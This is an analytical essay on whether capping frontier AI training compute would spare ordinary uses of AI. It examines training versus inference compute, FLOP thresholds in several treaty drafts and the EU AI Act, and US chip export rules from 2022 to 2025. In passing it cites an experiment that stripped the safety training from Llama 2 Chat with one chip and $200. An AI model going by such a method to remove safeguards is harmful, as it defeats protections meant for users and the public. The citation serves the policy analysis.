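# Does restricting only frontier AI training compute spare ordinary economic uses of AI?

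## The argument and the terms it uses

Computing power is one of the few inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) that a government can withhold. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but the specialised chips on which companies train large models are physical goods that only a handful of firms can make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips to China, and researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how much computing anyone may put into a single model. Such measures can also affect hospitals, banks and universities, which use the same chips. Some proposals therefore aim only at the largest training runs, which produce the most capable or "frontier" models, and would leave everyone free to run, adapt and sell AI below that level. Supporters consider such a limit narrow and therefore easier to justify. Whether it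 would spare ordinary economic uses of AI depends mostly on how far training can be separated from use in practice.

Suppose a country's health ministry wants a medical chatbot that answers patients' questions in the national language. The ministry could pay a foreign company for access to a model over the internet. It could also download a model and run it on servers in the capital, perhaps after training it a little further on local treatment guidelines. Neither option requires the thousands or tens of thousands of linked chips used in one frontier training run. A control on frontier training compute alone would let the country have its chatbot but stop it from assembling that cluster. If the chatbot can be run without such a cluster, the country gives up only something it was probably never going to build. But if serving ten million people requires the same chips in the same sort of building,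 the control is much less narrow than it seems.

### Training, inference and how to count them

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. In pre-training, the model first learns general patterns from a vast body of data, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples or training it on people's judgements of its answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that post-training typically takes much less computing than pre-training. Even so, a later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a separate limit on post-training.

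Inference means running the finished model to produce output. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but many answers together use a lot. Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute was already used for inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Users can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each task, which researchers call inference-time scaling.

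Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that go into producing a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. FLOP/s measures how many operations the hardware performs each second. According to an estimate in the draft treaty of 2025, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At the same efficiency, 160 chips would perform the same total in under a day.

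A limit in FLOP (total operations) applies to a piece of work, such as a training run, while a limit in FLOP/s (operations per second) applies to hardware, whatever it is used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, lists both as possible thresholds, along with total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use to measure a chip's computing power. A training-only control, which limits frontier training and nothing else, is most naturally set in FLOP. A capacity cap limits how much hardware a party may own or rent, for any purpose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked, set reporting thresholds in both units, at 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

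People can use a model they did not train in two ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider can cut off a customer's access. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware, and the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. Customers who rent computing power, by contrast, get the use of chips and decide what to run on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines "compute providers" as companies that rent out hardware, and excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models.

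### Ordinary economic use

Ordinary economic use means using, adapting or building AI for commerce, public services or research without frontier training. Different kinds of ordinary use have very different hardware requirements.

- **Calling a hosted model.** The user needs an account and an internet connection, and no AI chips at all.
- **Running a downloaded model.** By 2023 the image generator Stable Diffusion could run, slowly, on a phone. Serving a large model to a whole population takes a data centre.
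- **Fine-tuning.** This can be very cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stripped out the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.
- **Mid-scale training.** A developer may build a model from scratch well below the frontier, or continue the pre-training of an existing one, say on text in the national language.
- **Running recommender systems.** These models choose which products, films or posts each customer sees, and like search engines and translation services they work continuously for very large numbers of people.
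- **Scientific computing.** AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for GPT-4. Much other scientific work, such as simulation, involves no AI.

Ordinary uses of AI are often small, but they need not be. The first safeguard that Sastry and colleagues propose is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from control. A summary of their paper by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence contrasts data centres as big as football fields with the graphics chip in a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster. The exclusion protects students and university laboratories. A national translation service is also an ordinary use, but it may require large-scale AI computing, which the exclusion does not cover.

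### The five premises

Proponents have made the case for narrow denial in pieces, over several papers. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A rule can single out frontier training.
2. The danger to be prevented comes from frontier training.
3. Ordinary use fits within the computing that is left.
4. Hosted models, open-weight models and mid-scale training give excluded states adequate access to AI.
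5. A denial this narrow is easier to justify than a broad one.

The premises depend on one another. If suppliers cannot distinguish a frontier training run from other work on chips they have already sold, they must withhold the chips, and the argument then depends on how much ordinary use can continue without them. If some of the danger comes from running models at large scale, a rule against training alone would miss that danger, and a rule broad enough to cover it would also restrict ordinary use. The closing claim about justification is comparative, so it could be true of a denial that still did more harm than good.

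What a rule forbids can also differ from what people lose because of it. A country might lose its translation service under a law that mentions only training runs, if the monitoring it requires made suppliers unwilling to ship chips there. A broad capacity cap might have no effect on a small economy where nobody wanted that much hardware. Supporters of narrow controls mostly describe what the rule forbids, but the third and fourth premises are about what people lose. Assessing those premises requires evidence about demand for computing, which isn't found in the wording of a treaty.

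### Where the argument comes from

The idea comes from the literature on compute governance, the use of computing power to regulate AI. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed one of the early schemes for checking compliance with agreed rules on large training runs. Firmware on each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot, and supply-chain monitoring would stop anyone from amassing untracked chips. Shavit wrote that the system "does not curtail the use of consumer computing devices", an early version of the promise that restricting large training runs would leave other users unaffected.

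In December 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, was asking for comments on foreign customers who rent controlled chips over the internet. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, replied that renting allows "greater flexibility and precision" than selling. They called controls on physical chips "blunt by necessity". A few advanced chips would not give anyone in China a capability that the country lacked, but a buyer could pool many small purchases into a large cluster, and the exporter cannot control how the chips are used after the sale. A cloud company, by contrast, already meters each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at any time.

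Heim and Egan's recommendations were correspondingly mild. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who used computing above a high threshold, and would refuse to provide that much to firms on the US government's list of restricted entities. They would also report patterns of smaller jobs, in case a developer was splitting a large one among several providers. Heim and Egan advised against bans on whole countries "at this stage", partly because the models of 2023 had not yet proved to be a serious risk to national security. Their precision argument was thus originally a reason to restrict less computing. It also covers only rented computing, so it does not help a state that wants hardware on its own soil.

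Sastry and colleagues stated the idea most fully two months later. They estimated that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. They concluded that controls on these chips should leave "the overwhelming majority of chips" untouched. This is good evidence that AI controls need not disturb computing in general, but weak evidence that they would spare the ordinary use of AI, because they also note that large-scale inference, like large-scale training, needs high-performance systems in data centres. The controlled chips would be a far larger share of the chips that do AI work, which is the fair comparison.

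Sastry and colleagues also explain why they would regulate training, when most industries face rules on the sale and use of their products. They argue that regulators could never find every copy of a model, because anyone can run one on fairly little hardware, and that thieves might steal even a model whose weights its owner had kept private. Even a small deployment could do great harm, since a single user who designed a new pathogen with a model's help could share the design widely. These are strong reasons to act before a dangerous model exists, but they do not establish that use is safe. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment to be part of any regime for frontier AI, and they warn that specialised models trained with little computing may be dangerous as well. Their paper does not claim that most of the danger comes from frontier training, which a case for controlling only training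 would need to show.

One proposal would allow chips to be sold abroad while still preventing frontier training. Each chip would communicate at full speed with a fixed number of approved partners and only slowly with any others, so a buyer could build many small clusters but no large one. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) presented this as a more targeted version of the US export controls, but conceded that such chips did not exist. Sastry and colleagues had earlier called such mechanisms highly speculative and warned that the limits might hamper other workloads too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what the technology can deliver, finds that the international proposals still depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a developer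 trained.

Telling training from inference is more feasible where a cloud company owns the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that such companies can probably identify large-scale training, and measure how much computing each job uses, mostly with information they already have. A cluster running inference for customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a cluster in training usually reads data stored nearby. They add that they still need to make this method robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

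### One cap for every state, or denial to some

A limit on frontier training can mean two different policies. In the universal version, every state accepts the same cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts such a treaty, which forbids parties to allow any AI system, civilian or military, above an agreed amount of training compute. The draft includes an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world. The treaty's main obligation goes beyond training and also covers deploying, possessing and using systems above the cap. The cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Read literally, the treaty would have shut down every business that ran on GPT-4, in rich and poor countries alike.

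The 2025 draft is closer to a training-only rule. According to its notes, people will keep using models whose weights are already public because nobody could stop them, so the rule is meant only to prevent large modifications through post-training. But enforcement widens the rule's reach again. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on that draft, describes a regime that would also restrict research on more capable AI and would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters if they could run catastrophically dangerous models. Inspectors would then monitor hardware because of what it can run, whether or not anyone trains on it.

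In the selective version, suppliers deny advanced chips or large-scale computing to certain states (the "excluded states") but do not restrict themselves. The most detailed example is Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for AI development, and members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet them. A country could regain access by complying. Belfield describes this as "a high fence but a very small yard", citing chip shares that he and his co-authors had estimated.

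The proposed restriction affects more than training, however. Belfield writes that the incentive to join the agreement is access to the chips that both frontier training and large-scale inference require. This is in tension with the claim that the restriction is narrow. A country with no ambition to build a frontier model would have little reason to accept inspections if being denied chips did it no harm, so the agreement attracts members partly because staying out would hurt their ordinary uses of AI. He also sees an advantage in chips being hard to stockpile, because each generation soon goes out of date. The servers behind a national chatbot would go out of date in the same way.

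He acknowledges that critics could accuse the agreement, as they have accused the nuclear treaty, of unfairly dividing states that may hold a dangerous capability from states that may not. He expects that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He thinks the scheme would be an improvement for China, since the export controls of 2024 cut off advanced chips altogether and the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access to them.

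In practice, a universal restriction tends to become partly selective because some states will not sign. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which include export controls on AI chips. One of those three would also restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

What counts as "adequate access" depends on whether the cap binds everyone or only some countries are denied chips. Under a universal cap, no company may offer a model trained with more compute than the limit, so a country that relies on open-weight or mid-scale models is at no disadvantage to its competitors. Under selective denial, the suppliers keep improving their own models, and an excluded state must decide whether to buy access from the governments and firms that refused it the chips. Sastry and colleagues observe that computing in foreign data centres is exposed to price rises,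 espionage and political interference. A ministry that built its chatbot on a model hosted abroad would face those risks for as long as the chatbot ran.

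## Limits on the size of a training run

The simplest way to limit only frontier training is to count the operations in each run and ban runs above a set threshold. Any threshold formally satisfies the first premise, because it separates the runs above it from the runs below. It is harder to tell whether a given threshold separates frontier training from training by ordinary businesses and public bodies. Authors writing about dangerous frontier models have proposed thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

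### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it, with the formula

C = 6ND

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of words into which developers cut text. The 6 has two parts. For each token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. A finished model only needs the first step, so running it costs about two operations per parameter for each token.

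Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ listed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵. The formula leaves out post-training, failed experiments and some of the computation for long texts, but it is accurate enough to compare a training run with limits that differ by factors of ten.

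Three imaginary models will show what the limits mean:

- **8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 7 × 10²³ FLOP.
- **70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **100 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens:** 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

The two smaller ones match the Llama 3 models that Meta released in April 2024 for anyone to download. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars. At that rate, computing would cost about $700,000 for the 8-billion model, $6 million for the 70-billion model and $18 million for the 100-billion model. Salaries, data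 and failed attempts would add to this, but a mid-sized company or a ministry could afford to train any of the three today.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in the eight treaty proposals they compared. Four of the eight deal mainly with verification and give no numbers. The other four, including MIRI's draft, give numbers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues design a "pause button" that would let governments halt very large runs. *A Narrow Path* (2025) is a plan that Miotti and several colleagues wrote after his 2023 treaty draft. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a set of caps in his long essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised). The last row of the table shows the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, for comparison.

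| Proposal | Regulates runs from | Bans runs above | Post-training | Speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence for changes that add capability | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
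| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | No figure | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No ban | No separate ban | No limit |

Applied to the three models, the limits on run size give these results:

| Proposal | 8 billion (7 × 10²³) | 70 billion (6 × 10²⁴) | 100 billion active (2 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Prior approval and monitoring | Ban | Ban |
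| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Free | Free | Ban |
| *A Narrow Path* | Free | Free | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Free | Free | Licence |
| EU AI Act | Below the line | Below the line | Extra duties |

One entry is open to dispute. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny", which is milder than a ban, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a strict limit. A strict limit fits the rest of the proposal, which is meant to stop runs above a threshold. If the ceiling only triggers scrutiny, the 100-billion model might still go ahead after a review.

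MIRI's draft would affect far more than frontier training. Even the developer of the 8-billion model would have to hand over all its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side could refuse. According to the draft, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ line by mid-2025. MIRI describes its thresholds as far below today's frontier. It cites as precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the great powers had to scrap dozens of existing warships.

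At the high end, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay would ban training runs starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Their limits on run size would leave most ordinary developers alone. "Frontier only" does not have a settled meaning, even for a single author. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote, sets its ban a thousand times higher than the starting cap in his earlier treaty draft.

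Verification researchers tend to set the boundary by the amount of hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their methods to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors can oversee frontier work "without intruding on smaller-scale activities". Two thousand H100s running for three months at half their rated speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model's training run used, and much closer to Al Ramiah and colleagues' threshold than to MIRI's.

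Two proposals with the same limits on run size can still treat the same developer differently, because they also limit cluster speed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 100 of them and 10²⁰ to roughly 100,000. Under *A Narrow Path*, the 70-billion-parameter model is small enough that the training run needs no licence. But 100 H100s at half speed would take about four years to train it, so the developer would in practice have to use a larger cluster, which does need a licence. Aguirre's essay sets the limit on cluster speed ten times higher, and a cluster just below that limit could train the same model in about five months.

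The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it presumes pose "systemic risk". Providers must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company can still train the 100-billion model and sell it throughout the EU. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Act as support for using compute thresholds. It shows that a legislature can write a threshold into law, but it isn't a precedent for banning training runs above one. If the EU's threshold is too low, providers of some harmless models have extra paperwork, whereas a treaty ban at the same threshold would prevent those models from being built.

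### What the proposals allow for models in use

The numbers above concern new models. Most ordinary users want to run or adapt an existing model, and the four proposals treat those uses differently.

MIRI's draft agreement is the strictest on training but fairly permissive toward existing applications. Older models of any size could stay in use, and people could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. This limit also covers continued pre-training, because the draft classes all later work on an old model as post-training. By the 6ND formula, a developer could train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens, or an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion. Projects using a tenth of the compute limit would already need prior approval. The body that runs the agreement could also exempt uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even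 above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware rules in the same draft are much stricter. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under monitoring, even if it only ran old models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The draft calls this "not ... overly onerous", since cloud customers already work that way. But a bank or hospital that had bought its own servers to keep its data on the premises might find it onerous, because it would lose control of the machines even though it could keep its application.

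The draft's lenient treatment of ordinary users also depends on governments acting before a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already exists, the draft says, governments must control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise concentrate on pre-training but expect that later agreements may have to deal with inference or post-training, partly because of inference-time scaling.

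Al Ramiah and colleagues would control some uses of AI through the chips, in part with a licence that allows a chip a fixed number of operations before its owner must ask an authority for more. Answering customers' questions would use up this allowance, just as training would. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. An excluded state that had obtained chips could therefore lose all use of them.

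According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires developers to get a licence before modifying a model in a way that increases its capabilities, whatever the size of the training run. A company adapting a model to its own work would have to find out whether it needed a licence. Aguirre's caps apply to running models as well as training them. They are aimed at artificial general intelligence, which he expects to replace workers one for one, and he thinks less general systems can still make people more productive. His speed cap, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, allows very large services but still limits use.

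### Run size as a stand-in for danger

None of these authors claims that the number of operations measures danger directly. MIRI writes in its draft that it would rather limit what a model can do, and calls computational resources an "available proxy". Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the threshold as "pragmatic, albeit indirect". Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk, and that they use it because the field does not yet understand safety well enough for a better standard. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector might prove a run stayed below a limit on operations without anyone knowing whether that limit addressed the original worry.

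MIRI lists the main faults of the measure. A developer with better data and algorithms than a competitor can build a more capable model with fewer operations. Researchers know much less about the effects of computing used for post-training or inference than for pre-training. Some questions about how to count operations are also unsettled.

The main reply is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before a training run begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. By then, MIRI argues, it may be too late to contain the model. Outsiders can in principle check the developer's figure by monitoring the chips. Runs with more operations also cost more, so a developer is unlikely to spend millions of dollars on a forbidden run by accident. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that the testers thought to look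 for. But checking compliance with a compute limit is also hard, and Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they survey need years of further research.

This is a good reason for a treaty to count operations, but it gives little help in choosing the limit. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research on its own. Scaling laws let developers predict how a model's error in guessing the next token will fall as training grows, but not which practical abilities will appear. These predictions hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls its own choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

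A low limit is reasonable for someone who shares MIRI's fears, but it makes the rule less narrow. MIRI says that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it, and its limit is far below the compute used to train them. The ban would therefore cover many runs that MIRI expects to be harmless, as a safety margin against the few that might not be. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would spare those runs but leave much less margin if the danger begins at lower compute. A cautious rule has to restrict more ordinary development when there is more uncertainty about where the danger starts.

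The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements between August and October 2024. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role that training compute should play. Supporters of compute thresholds also want to use them for different purposes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites supporting proposals that include one for a national registry of large models and another on preventing human extinction. The roughness of the measure is a much smaller problem for a registry than for a ban.

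### Fixed and moving lines

Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date, because algorithms improve and growing budgets allow more models to exceed it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more added each year than the year before. A threshold that once applied to a handful of leading companies would then apply to many developers well behind them. These forecasts assume that no treaty prevents the runs, so they show how many projects a ban might stop.

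Better algorithms have the opposite effect. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, though it adds that recent data suggest a faster fall. At the estimated rate, a model as capable as today's 100-billion-parameter example would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 2 × 10²⁴ after two. After three years it would need 7 × 10²³, no more than the 8-billion-parameter model needs now. Three of the four treaty proposals would then let anyone train it without permission, and MIRI's would no longer ban it. The fall may also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven on its own, which is nearly two years' progress at that rate.

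A fixed limit can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while allowing abilities it once kept out. To hold the permitted abilities constant, regulators would have to lower the limit every year. If they started at 10²⁴ FLOP and divided by three each year, in a little over four years they would reach 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. The draft warns that on this path ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

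MIRI proposes to slow algorithmic progress. Its draft agreement restricts research that would make general AI more capable, and inspectors would check that approved runs used only techniques from a permitted list. If this worked, 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model of much the same capability in ten years as on the first day. But the agreement would then control what scientists may study as well as how large a model a company may train. MIRI accepts this reluctantly. It hopes to keep the restriction narrow outside AI, but concedes that within AI it may have to be "somewhat broad".

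Other proposals rely on revising the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene a panel of experts, who could lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Quick revision helps regulators keep up with the technology, but it could make a national model illegal when a company is halfway through planning it.

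The alternative is a threshold that rises with the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning found that such a rule would cover a fairly steady number of models, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Ordinary developers would be unlikely to reach the threshold, because it would stay just behind the leaders. The idea makes little sense under a universal cap, however, because the threshold would stop rising if nobody could train a larger model.

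A limit that rises with the largest training runs suits selective denial better than a fixed one, because the suppliers keep training larger models themselves and the limit for excluded states can rise behind them. It would keep those states a fixed distance behind in computing, but it would not stop them from eventually gaining any particular ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that the computing used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If this continues, and the computing needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an excluded state held to a tenth of the largest run could lawfully match today's best model in less than a year.

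## Whether chips can be barred from training but left free for inference

A limit on operations only works if someone can check how owners use their chips. A supplier who cannot inspect a foreign data centre might instead export only chips that run models well but train them badly. The first premise would then hold for hardware as well as for training runs. Training and inference place different demands on a chip, and since 2022 US officials have based several export rules on the properties that matter to each, but none of these rules has restricted training without also restricting inference.

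### What each kind of work needs

Three speeds matter here. Arithmetic speed is how many operations a chip can perform each second, memory bandwidth is how fast it reads data from its own memory, and link speed is how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

Pre-training needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Each chip processes thousands of tokens together, so every parameter it fetches from memory is used in many calculations, and the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. The developer divides the text among thousands of chips, which must combine their corrections to the parameters after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is 140 gigabytes (GB). The links inside a server of H100s, at 900 GB per second, can move that much in well under a second. At 1 GB per second, the transfer would take more than two minutes,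 and the chips would have to wait.

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. This stage resembles training, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), and arithmetic speed usually limits it. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token the chip must read the model's parameters again, and it performs only about two operations per byte, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode, and most of the arithmetic units are idle.

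*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the two limits in one formula, the roofline model:

speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decode for a single user supplies two. If the 70-billion-parameter model takes up one byte per parameter, an H100 can write at most 48 tokens a second for that user, with less than 1% of its arithmetic speed in use.

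A busy service makes better use of the chip, because one reading of the parameters can produce the next token for many users. *SPAD* (2025), a design for specialised inference chips, confirms that arithmetic can become the limit on decode when the chip serves a large batch of requests. By the formula, an H100 would reach that point at about 150 simultaneous users. In practice it reaches that point later, if at all, because it must also read a separate record of each conversation, the key-value cache, and this reading grows with the number of users.

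Training and inference differ most in the number of linked chips they need. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so nine H100s can hold the model. A company with more customers runs more copies, and the copies don't need to exchange data with one another. The company may end up with as many chips as a frontier developer, but it can arrange them in small groups.

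Within a group, though, the same graphics processing unit (GPU) does both jobs well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as the de facto standard for both training and inference. Makers have usually produced inference versions by scaling down a training system, and *Challenges and Research Directions* reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or one of Google's equivalent chips, solely for language-model inference. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years. Successive generations have therefore suited training and prefill better than decode.

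### Four years of export parameters

US rules have used each of the three speeds at some point. The table lists manufacturers' specifications for the versions of these chips that fit eight-chip servers. TPP, the US measure of computing power, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
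|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |

The October 2022 rule came closest to singling out training. It restricted only chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB per second. Fast chips with links below that speed could still be exported. These suited inference because a small group of chips can serve a model without exceptional links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, which kept the arithmetic performance and memory of the A100 and H100 but had slower links.

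CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained at the time that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided such chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the rule. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. A lighter notification procedure covered some weaker chips. BIS added the lower TPP figure because a buyer could replace a few powerful chips with many weaker ones.

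The change brought more ordinary uses under control. DIGITIMES (2023) listed the affected chips as including the A800, the H800, the L40S (a data-centre chip with no fast links) and the RTX 4090 (a gaming card). CSET observed that the new rule controlled "a lot more chips" than those needed to train frontier models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had never presented training as its only concern. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it expressed concern about China's "development and deployment" of advanced models for military purposes. The same document records a complaint that the earlier rule was so complex that smaller firms might block legitimate sales out of caution.

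The 2023 rule limited chips' arithmetic performance but not their memory, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under those limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold for one part of the notification band, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold for the other. Yet its memory is faster than the H100's. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 can generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for an H100.

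The H20 was thus the nearest thing to an inference chip that Nvidia sold in quantity, but its slow arithmetic still hampered some ordinary uses. At full rated speed, it takes 9.5 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt with the same model, while an H100 takes 1.4 seconds. The H20 also reaches its arithmetic limit at about 18 simultaneous users, which caps its total output at about 1,050 tokens a second. An H100 could in principle write about 7,000. A ministry whose chatbot read long treatment guidelines before answering would need several times as many H20s as H100s, even though the H20 writes faster for a single patient.

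In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, so a chip could now be restricted for being good at decode. That summer the government agreed to license the H20 in return for a share of the revenue, but it did so as part of a trade bargain and never issued a finding that inference chips were safe to sell.

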